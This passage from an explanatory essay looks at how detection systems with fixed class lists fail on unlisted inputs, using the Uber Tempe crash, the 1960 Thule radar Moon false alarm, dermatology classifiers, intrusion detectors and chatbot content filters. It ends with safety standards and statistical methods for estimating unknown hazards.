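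Volvo's results may be optimistic because it assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and because the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

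Volvo's system was off on the night of the crash. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere. The brake module also could not choose between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities.

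### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, rather than the software. It found that she failed to do so because she was visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Video service records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

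An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with a clear view of Herzberg 74 metres ahead. The NTSB calculated that a driver who applied full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. In a visibility test four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. The street lighting was adequate, but the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates what a driver would notice in ordinary traffic.

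The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The company's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

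The NTSB listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on his website. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB described an inevitable loss of vigilance from 72 routine trips around the same route, then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The final report contains plenty to support him. It describes humans as very poor at monitoring automation and less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer.

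Green's argument does less to excuse streaming a television show, which goes well beyond a gradual loss of attention. But the operator's failure is hard to separate from the software's design. Uber's emergency rule held back the brakes because the company assumed she was watching, yet it did little to make sure she was. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg, who agreed with the findings, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable and avoidable.

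### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed all four rules to some extent. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. It also used the past movement of unknown objects to predict their paths, but the NTSB doesn't report whether Uber gave them goals too. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

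With the higher jerk limit alone, and maximum deceleration still at 7 m/s², a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds would have reached Herzberg at about 22 mph instead of 34, by the same arithmetic.

Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and began setting up a formal safety management system, which the NTSB recommended it complete. Another developer has since acquired the division, and the NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

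When the NTSB asked for an assessment of the changes, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. The software then began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

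This was the company's own simulation of a single event that its engineers had studied closely. The new version also included changes that Uber didn't describe to the NTSB, so the result doesn't show which changes were responsible. Because the new software classified Herzberg correctly, the simulation didn't test what would happen if the labels alternated again. A more informative test would have kept the original sequence of labels and changed only how the software handled tracking history.

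Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. At the time, it was testing at up to 25 mph. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait longer before deciding an object is a threat. The result is reassuring for the Pittsburgh loop, but it is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

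## The same failure in radar, medicine, network security and content filters

Like the software whose rules failed in Tempe, missile-warning radars, skin-disease classifiers, network intrusion detectors and chatbot filters rely on fixed lists. One radar raised an alarm over something harmless, but an intrusion detector or a content filter is more likely to let something harmful through unnoticed.

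### The Moon over Thule

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars meant to give at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first site, near Thule in Greenland, started operating on 1 October 1960 and four days later reported the rising Moon as a missile attack.

The most reliable account is Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified official history written for the Air Defense Command. Ray explains that each of Thule's four search radars swept two flat fans of radio energy across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. When an object passed through the fans, the radar measured its position, course and speed. A computer then estimated its trajectory and predicted where it would land.

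In effect, the system was designed to detect one thing, an incoming missile, and to disregard a short list of others. The Air Force's 1957 requirement called for the system to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement does not include the Moon or satellites, although the Air Force issued the requirement a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1.

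A radar works out how far away something is from the time its echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

An echo from a missile at the search radar's maximum range of 2,500 nautical miles returns in about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. A simple radar matches each echo to the latest pulse, so a very late echo can look like one from a nearby object. This would explain why, as Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes, the Moon's echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles.

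Other measurements should have identified the Moon. In the memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a former technician at the site, recalls that the angles and speeds didn't fit the computer's model of a threat, but that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer. The system had no category for the Moon, so it treated the Moon as the closest category it had.

At North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) headquarters in Colorado, the alarm reached level five, the highest at the time. The staff noticed that no impact predictions followed and treated the alarm as false. The timing didn't fit a missile either, because the Moon entered the upper radar fan 20 minutes after the lower one, and a missile would probably have taken only a minute or two.

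Popular versions are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles. Ray gives neither figure. Wright acknowledges that sources disagree about whether the officers stayed calm or nearly panicked. Time describes bombers poised on runways across the continent, and McManus says the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain bunker were locked for hours. The bunker detail can't be right, because the operations centre was still in an ordinary building at Ent Air Force Base. McManus worked on Thule's tracking radar, which wasn't finished until 1961, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him.

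The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes declassified documents on false warnings, agrees with Ray that officers quickly understood the report was wrong. The alarm certainly happened, but there is only weak evidence that it brought the United States close to launching anything.

According to Wright, nobody had considered the problem during design. If so, the designers overlooked something radar specialists already knew. *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (ODDR&E), notes that detecting an echo from the Moon had been a remarkable achievement only a few years earlier. Transmitters had since become so powerful that such echoes were a nuisance and had to be screened out.

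The plans for Thule included tracking radars that would follow individual objects and reduce false alarms, but the Air Force left them out of the first phase to save money. Thule therefore went into service without one of its main ways to check what the search radars had found.

Engineers soon fixed the problem. McManus describes a device called the "Moon Gater", which operators switched on when they expected moonrise in the radar's field of view. It changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so the frequency had changed at least once before an echo could return from the Moon.

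Test equipment and vehicles near the radar reflectors then caused more false alarms, because the computer reported their electrical interference as threats. The Air Force fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the test equipment into shielded rooms. Next, satellites and their fragments set off alarms at Thule and at the second site in Alaska until engineers installed another modification in July 1961. Within about nine months, the operators had found three kinds of input that the original design didn't handle, and each needed its own fix. They found them quickly because every one set off an alarm at headquarters.

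### Skin diseases outside the list

A skin-disease classifier suggests a diagnosis from photographs of a patient's skin. Developers need many examples of each condition to train the classifier, but most conditions are rare. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied how to handle conditions with too few examples.

Their data came from 17 clinical sites in California and Hawaii and included 14,427 cases, each with up to six photographs taken on ordinary digital cameras. Several dermatologists had diagnosed each case. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases became the class list, and the other 199, some with only one case, were treated as "outliers".

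No single outlier condition matters much to the totals, but in the wider collection they made up about 20% of cases. This puts a ceiling on any classifier that must choose one of the 26. If such a classifier were right about 90% of the patients with common conditions, its accuracy over all patients would be:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 0% = 72%

The score would still be 90% on a test set limited to the 26 conditions. The 18-point drop comes entirely from patients with other conditions, for whom every answer the classifier can give is wrong. It assigns each of them to the nearest known class, and the result looks like any other diagnosis.

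The cut-off of 100 cases resembles the one that removed wheelchairs from the nuScenes benchmark, but Roy and colleagues also rated each rare condition low, medium or high for the harm it could cause if untreated. They spread these ratings evenly across the training, validation and test sets, so a tester can check whether a system misses the dangerous unknowns more often than the trivial ones.

They also made sure that no rare condition appeared in more than one of those sets. They trained the classifier on some of the rare conditions as examples of unfamiliar cases, so if the same conditions had appeared in the test, it might have scored well just by memorising them. Roy and colleagues point out that this separation may make the test harder than real use, where some of the rare conditions a clinic sees will have been in the training data.

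The rare conditions are hard to detect because they look so much like the common ones. Many tests of *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs that differ from the training data, use images from an entirely different collection. A dog is easy to tell apart from a rash, but two rashes can differ only in small details. Roy and colleagues report that their method, which gives the classifier several "none of these" classes instead of one, detected unfamiliar conditions better than earlier methods that also trained on outliers.

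*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy images* (Combalia and colleagues, 2022) analysed entries to the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public competition whose test set included conditions missing from the training images. Entrants knew this and could answer "none of the others". The algorithms were right on 6% of the images of these conditions and expert dermatologists on 26%, although the algorithms beat the experts on most of the conditions that were in the training images. The 25 best entries labelled 47% of the images of missing conditions as malignant, which in a clinic could have led to many unnecessary biopsies.

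The experts also scored low, so having a person check the classifier's answer is not a complete solution. But a doctor who is unsure can send a tissue sample to a laboratory, and that test doesn't depend on the classifier's list of conditions. If the classifier confidently reports a harmless condition, the doctor may see no reason to order the test.

Newer systems cover more conditions. PanDerm, a skin-imaging model described in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, was trained on over two million images. In one trial, it helped health workers who were not dermatologists choose between 128 conditions, and their diagnostic accuracy rose by 16.5%. A list that long would leave far fewer patients without a correct entry, but it still has fewer conditions than the 225 in Roy and colleagues' data. The trial tested how well the model helps with conditions on its list, and provides little evidence of how it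 would handle the others.

### New attacks on computer networks

Many intrusion detectors compare network traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. An attack without a signature matches nothing, so the detector passes it as ordinary traffic, much as a car's detector may classify an unfamiliar object as road surface. The network's owner may not find out until stolen data appears for sale or an analyst reviews old logs.

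Machine learning seemed to remove the need to describe attacks in advance, because developers could train a system on a network's normal traffic and have it report anything unusual. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations hardly ever used such systems, even though researchers had been proposing them for years.

Their main answer was that learning systems are much better at finding things similar to past examples than at finding things that don't belong. A spam filter works well because its developers can train it on many examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic, and its designers have to assume that those examples cover everything normal, which they rarely do. Traffic varies enormously from hour to hour, and a new video service or a software update can look more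 unusual than a careful intruder.

An analyst also learns very little from the "unusual" label. The detector can identify traffic that differs from past traffic but not whether the difference matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson called a semantic gap. Someone then has to investigate the traffic.

The number of investigations soon becomes unmanageable, because attacks are rare. Suppose that a company's network handles 10 million connections a day and that 100 of them are attacks. A detector finds 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless connections:

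true alarms = 0.9 × 100 = 90

false alarms ≈ 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours a day. The company will probably raise the alarm threshold until the workload is manageable, which will cause it to miss the quietest attacks first.

Some later work challenges the pessimistic reading of this argument. Kitsune, a detector that Mirsky and colleagues presented in 2018, learned what was normal on a small network without labelled attacks. It then detected several kinds of attack on cameras and other connected devices about as well as slower systems did.

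Arp and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, re-examined one of those attacks, in which malicious software called Mirai spread through the network. They found that a simple statistical test did at least as well as Kitsune's collection of neural networks. The attack changed the traffic so obviously that detecting it was weak evidence that a system could detect subtler ones. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological problems in each.

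Sommer and Paxson argued that detecting new attacks with learning systems is harder than it looks and that researchers should test these systems in realistic conditions. They did not claim it was impossible, and Kitsune is a fair counterexample to the idea that such systems always fail. The objection about false alarms has held up better, because it follows from the rarity of attacks, whichever algorithm a company chooses.

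### Content filters with a list of harms

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model to check what users ask and what the chatbot replies. The first version of Meta's Llama Guard, one of the best-known public examples, came out in 2023 with six categories of harm, including violence and hate, sexual content and criminal planning. Llama Guard 3, released a year later, had 14. The additions included privacy, intellectual property and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice.

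For each text, Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories that the text violates. "Safe" therefore covers both ordinary conversation and any harm outside its 14 categories. For example, a chatbot might encourage a lonely user to stop seeing friends and rely on the chatbot instead. None of the categories clearly describes this, so the filter could pass every message while working as its developers intended.

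Such a harm is also hard to find by reading one message at a time, because each reply may be harmless and only the pattern worrying. Developers are more likely to learn of it from complaints, news reports or researchers who read whole conversations than from the filter's statistics.

Filters can perform very well on the harms they list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote rules for which content to allow and which to block, then used a language model to generate training examples from them. The work concentrated on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests, the share of attempts that got past the model's protections fell from 86% to 4.4%. This is strong evidence about those subjects but no evidence about harms that the rules leave out, and the developers did not claim it was.

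Content filters can do badly on unfamiliar prompts even when the harm is on their list. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts. The filter with the best overall score correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. The new prompts differed from the old ones in more than their subject, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a missing category. Still, a high score on well-known test prompts can be a poor guide to how a filter handles others, possibly because some filters were trained on similar prompts.

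One response is to let the operator supply the list. DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks conversations against a policy written by whoever runs the chatbot. A bank could forbid its assistant to recommend particular shares, a rule that would make no sense in a general list of harms. Hoover and colleagues report that DynaGuard matched conventional filters on the standard categories and also handled these custom rules.

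OpenAI released models of the same kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on complex risks. The choice is partly between speed and accuracy, because an operator can add a written rule the same day but may need months to collect that many examples. Both methods require someone to think of the harm before writing the rule or collecting the examples.

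### What differs between the cases

| System | Cost of a false alarm | Time for a person to check | Is anyone exploiting the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Forces on alert; at worst, a nuclear launch | Minutes | An enemy could |
| Skin-disease classifier | A needless referral or biopsy | Usually days | No |
| Intrusion detector | Analysts' time; blocked work | Hours or days, while the attack continues | Yes |
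| Content filter | A refused legitimate request | Usually none before the reply | Yes |
| Automated car | Sudden braking; at worst, a rear-end crash | Seconds at most | Rarely |

The staff at Thule needed only a few minutes because they could compare the alarm with something else the system should have produced. Similar checks exposed later false warnings. In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into NORAD's live displays. The National Security Archive quotes an account by Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, in which the national security adviser was a minute from waking the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning, and commanders again found nothing unusual on the sensors.

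Neither fault was a missing category, but a second source of information can help with both kinds of problem if it doesn't share the first one's blind spot. In October 1960 Thule was the only BMEWS site in operation, so operators had no other radar in the chain to check it against.

After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that the officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. People judge an ambiguous alarm partly by what they already expect, so the same staff, given the same few minutes, might not always reach the right answer.

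A missing category is far more dangerous when an opponent can exploit it. In medicine, no opponent chooses the cases, so Roy and colleagues' estimate that a fifth of them fall outside the list is a reasonable forecast for similar clinics. Network security and content filters have no such stable figure, because an attacker who discovers an unlisted input that appears in only one in a million ordinary messages can send it every time. Missile defence has the same difficulty. The Moon's radar echo was an accident, but in its 1961 assessment the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to surround its warheads with decoys that no one knew how to distinguish from them.

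Cars are more like medicine in this respect, because few people try to fool them and most unlisted objects appear by chance. Designers can therefore learn from how often such objects appear on ordinary roads. But a doctor can wait for a laboratory result, and NORAD's staff had minutes to notice that an impact prediction was missing, while the operator in Tempe had less than six seconds.

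## Listing what a system may meet and estimating what the list omits

Designers and assessors can find many missing categories before release by listing what a system is likely to meet and working out what it would do in each case. The list will still leave things out, but test records can give a rough idea of how often the system will encounter something new.

For example, a company might plan to run delivery robots on the pavements of a university town. Each robot is knee-high and travels at up to 6 km/h. Its class list has four entries: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and "other". The robot predicts that pedestrians and cyclists will stay on their current course, vehicles will follow the road, and anything labelled "other" will stay still.

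### The procedure

The company begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the robots are meant to work. "Pavements in the town centre" is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether the robots will run at night, in snow or past the football ground on match days. The definition in ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), also includes the system's speed and sensing range. Someone or something has to enforce each limit. If the robots are not meant to run in snow, a member of staff has to watch the forecast or the robot has to detect snow.

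Next, the team lists what the robots could meet within those limits. The list needs objects, which come to mind first, as well as states (a van in reverse gear), behaviours (a child chasing a ball) and settings (a crossing with a broken signal). The team will find more of these by walking the routes at different hours than by holding a meeting.

Combinations soon make the list unmanageable. With 40 kinds of object, 5 states, 10 behaviours and 20 settings, there are 40 × 5 × 10 × 20 = 40,000 combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of entries, which here takes at least 40 × 20 = 800 tests, since each object has to appear in each setting. Testing pairs can miss gaps that appear only when three ordinary things occur together. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground,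 the car should stop and then go when the way is clear, but if the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

For each entry, the team asks which class the system would assign, what motion it would predict and what it would do. They should answer by staging the encounter or replaying recorded sensor data, because engineers' guesses about their own classifier can be wrong. Many gaps appear only at the last step, when the system assigns the correct class but still takes a bad action.

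The team will find entries it missed by checking incident records and asking people at risk. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), ISO 21448 names accident data and field experience among the sources that developers can use. Crash forms also have fixed categories, so the written descriptions may be more useful than the totals. Near misses often go unrecorded, but wheelchair users, blind people, street cleaners and parents with prams can describe them. If asked beforehand, the student whom a robot trapped in the road in Pittsburgh could have quickly explained the problem with kerb ramps.

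Finally, the company records what it has left out, why, who decided, and what would prompt a review of the decision. If it chooses not to train the robots on horses, the entry might read: "Mounted police attend football matches. Robots stay in the depot on match days. Review if the stables on Mill Lane reopen." Without such an entry, a new manager might extend the service to match days without knowing that horses were the reason for the limit.

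### Ten rows for a delivery robot

The table shows part of what the team might produce.

| Thing met | Class assigned | Predicted motion | Action | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking towards the robot | Pedestrian | Keeps walking | Moves aside | No tests yet with runners |
| Wheelchair user in the road, heading for a kerb ramp | Pedestrian | Keeps moving towards the ramp | Stops on the ramp | Blocks the only way off the road |
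| Toddler on a balance bike | Cyclist | Rides straight on | Passes at the usual distance | Child may swerve or fall |
| Dog on a long lead | Other | Stays still | Drives between dog and owner | No detection of the lead |
| Man lying in a doorway, legs across the pavement | Other | Stays still | Steers closely round his feet | He may move, or need help |
| Van reversing across the pavement | Vehicle | Follows the road | Carries on | No class for "reversing" |
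| Crossing guard holding up a sign | Pedestrian | Stands still | Crosses when the road looks clear | No response to the signal |
| Open cellar hatch | None | None | Drives into it | No detection of missing ground |
| Wet concrete behind plastic tape | None | None | Drives through the tape | No detection of tape or surface |
| Crowd leaving a concert | Pedestrian | All keep walking | Stops where it is | People may trip over the robot |

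Only a few of these gaps need a new class. A "dog" class might help if the robot also learned to keep clear of the space between a dog and its owner. For the kerb ramp, the robot needs a rule about where to wait, and for the crowd, it may need a limit on operating hours. The robot labels the van correctly but ignores its direction of travel when predicting its path, so the path prediction needs fixing. The hatch needs a different kind of detection because there is no object to classify.

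The rows also differ in urgency. An open hatch may be rare and damage only the robot, while dogs on leads are common and an owner who trips could break a hip. If the team can fix only three gaps before launch, it needs to estimate frequency and harm for each row, and most of its first estimates will be little better than guesses.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality". A braking system with no broken parts or software bugs can still be dangerous if its specification is incomplete or its sensors aren't good enough. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. The 2022 first edition of ISO 21448 is still current, although ISO lists it as due for revision. It applies to production road vehicles other than mopeds, so the makers of a pavement robot would be using its method voluntarily.

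The standard separates two kinds of weakness. A "performance insufficiency" is a technical limit, such as a camera's short range at night. An "insufficiency of specification" is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as an unmodelled category. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification omits it.

The standard also divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they would lead to hazardous behaviour. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the numbering:

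| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult walks towards the robot | Area 2: the open cellar hatch |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: something no one listed, which the robot handles safely | Area 3: something no one listed, which the robot handles dangerously |

Adding the hatch to the table moved it from area 3 to area 2. If the company adds and tests a sensor that detects holes, the hatch moves to area 1. The areas represent numbers of scenarios, not risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues point out. A developer could therefore clear hundreds of trivial scenarios out of area 2 and leave the most dangerous one there.

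Whether a scenario counts as "known" also depends on whose knowledge is meant. Madala and Do separate what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle and to a single machine-learning model. The people who labelled nuScenes knew about wheelchairs, but a detector trained only on the ten benchmark classes had no class for them. Engineers can therefore place a scenario in the "known" half of their chart even though the software has no way to represent it.

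The developer must explicitly evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion "with sufficient confidence". The criterion might be no more than one accident in a given distance, based on traffic statistics. The developer turns it into a validation target that can be tested, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Before release, the developer must also define a process for monitoring vehicles in service, where some gaps will still emerge.

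Developers must largely decide for themselves how to measure area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating remaining risk but no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Yet *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that an acceptance criterion stated as a probability of harm per hour forces the developer to put numbers on everything that contributes to that probability.

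ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is relevant to class lists because it covers the data developers use to train and test their models. Developers can add a missing category more easily when they specify the training data than after the vehicle is built.

### UL 4600 and safety cases

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so it suits the delivery robot better. Its third edition came out in March 2023. The standard is built around a *safety case*. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

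A safety case for the robot might start from the claim that it is acceptably safe on the town's pavements between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. That claim would rest on four others:

- The robot responds safely to everything on the company's list. The evidence is the table and the test results behind each row.
- It will rarely meet anything that is not on the list. The evidence is an estimate from test records.
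- When it does, it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The evidence might be its low speed and weight, and tests with objects that the developers of its classifier had never seen.
- The company will find out and correct the problem. The evidence is a working process for reviewing incidents, with a named person in charge.

An assessor can challenge each of these separately. The format also requires developers to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in the code. A safety case for the Uber car that crashed in Tempe would have needed a claim such as "an object labelled 'other' will not move into the car's path". Uber's test operators, who routinely met people crossing mid-block, could have told an assessor that this was false.

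UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), gives teams lists of prompts, which are topics that the safety case should address. According to its scope, the lists are not exhaustive, design teams are expected to add their own items, and the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". An excerpt on GlobalSpec describes a car that is the first to be directed into a farm field for overflow parking, with no lane markings, no one to help, and cows and hay bales scattered about. If the car's operational design domain includes such fields, its developer has to account for these conditions. Madala and Do report that UL 4600 also suggests feedback loops for tracking unknowns as they emerge.

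Two criticisms apply to this whole approach. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of industry safety standards emphasises specifically identified hazards, which suits an open world poorly, and carries over assumptions from vehicles with a human supervisor. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by requiring developers to consider unknown scenarios, including hazards that no one has identified. A safety case can also be well organised and wrong, because the developer writes it to show that the product is safe and may not look hard for evidence against that. The second of the robot's four claims is the easiest to make but the hardest to support, and supporting it requires some statistics.

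### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the robots cross side streets 3,000 times in testing without a failure. The failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 3,000 crossings to miss it. If each crossing fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

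(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean crossings, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At 50,000 crossings a year, the company's test record is consistent with up to 50 failures annually.

The rule needs no list of hazards because it puts a limit on failures from all causes together, including causes no one has thought of. It therefore suits ISO 21448's example of a validation target, an endurance run without hazardous behaviour. To support a limit of one hazardous event in 10,000 hours, the run has to last about 30,000 hours. Fifty robots working twelve hours a day would finish in 50 days, but those days could all fall in one summer, and the run could then miss hazards that occur only in other seasons.

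The amount of testing needed rises steeply for severe outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car causes less than one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for human drivers, a developer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death. A major software change partway through makes the earlier miles weaker evidence, because a different system drove them.

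A clean record is also reliable only if someone would have noticed a failure. If a robot clips a blind man's cane and drives on because its software treated the cane as background, the log shows a normal trip. The 3,000 crossings count as clean only if someone watched them or reviewed video recorded independently of the robot's detections.

Similar trials provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the 3,000 crossings took place at ten junctions, the company has learned a lot about those ten but little about other junctions. Failures can also happen at the same time. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that puts out all the traffic lights. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 vehicles cope, about 20 will still be in trouble in the same city at once.

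### How often the next thing will be new

A second calculation uses what the robots have met. Suppose that staff review 10,000 encounters on video and sort them by type, such as "adult walking" or "dog on a lead". Forty types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is:

types seen exactly once / all encounters = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

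Of the 10,000 encounters, 40 were each the only example of their type. The last encounter to arrive was of a new type only if it was one of those 40. If the encounters came in no particular order, each was equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one was of a new type was 40 in 10,000. The chance for the next one is almost the same.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that the method's systematic error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so it is negligible with 10,000 encounters. Random error matters more, because with only 40 single sightings, the estimate could easily be off by 0.1 percentage points in either direction.

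If the fleet has 5,000 encounters a day, 0.4% means that about 20 of the first day's encounters will be with things the staff have never recorded. Those could be 20 encounters with the same new street sculpture or one each with 20 different things. The estimate doesn't show which, or how dangerous the encounters will be.

The staff must sort the encounters themselves, because the robot has only four labels and would record a man with a wheelbarrow as "cyclist" and would not record a hatch. Its records would contain no rare types, so the estimate would be near zero. The staff must also count encounters rather than video frames. If each encounter contributed two frames, every type would appear at least twice, and the estimate would be exactly zero.

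The answer also depends on how finely the staff divide the types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 types, adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. The share of recordings in thinly covered types rose with each division, and with finer divisions still, about 95% of the recordings belonged to types with fewer than five examples. Almost any dataset would look sparse if divided finely enough, though Pal and colleagues take this result as a sign that training data leaves most real situations poorly covered.

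For the robot, "dog" may be too broad a type and "brown dog on a two-metre lead at dusk" too narrow. A workable rule is to give two things the same type if the robot should treat them alike. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar rule for failures, which counts a failure as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it. Counting only new failures is also closer to what the company wants to know, since a robot can pass plenty of unfamiliar things safely.

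### Checking the estimate repeatedly

Test teams rarely fix the number of trials in advance. They test for a while, look at the result, and carry on if it isn't good enough. This undermines an ordinary 95% bound, because its 5% chance of being wrong applies to a single check planned in advance. A team that checks every day and stops on the first good result has many chances to stop on a lucky one, so its chance of error can be well above 5%.

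Li and colleagues have developed an upper bound on the chance that an AI system will fail in a new way, and it stays valid however often the team checks the results. The method works like an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that this chance is below some threshold *u*, say 10%. In the simplest version, each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + *u*, or 1.1, and each test with one multiplies it by *u*, or 0.1. If the chance really is 10% or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and there is at most a 5% chance that the money will ever reach £20. The team can therefore stop testing as soon as the money reaches £20 and claim with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

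With no new failures, that takes 32 tests, since 1.1³² ≈ 21. The rule of three would require about 30, so being able to check after every test adds only about two tests in this case. Each new failure adds many more, because it wipes out the gains from about 24 clean tests. The full method reduces this effect by averaging over many bet sizes and starting dates, so that a run of early failures doesn't ruin the gambler permanently.

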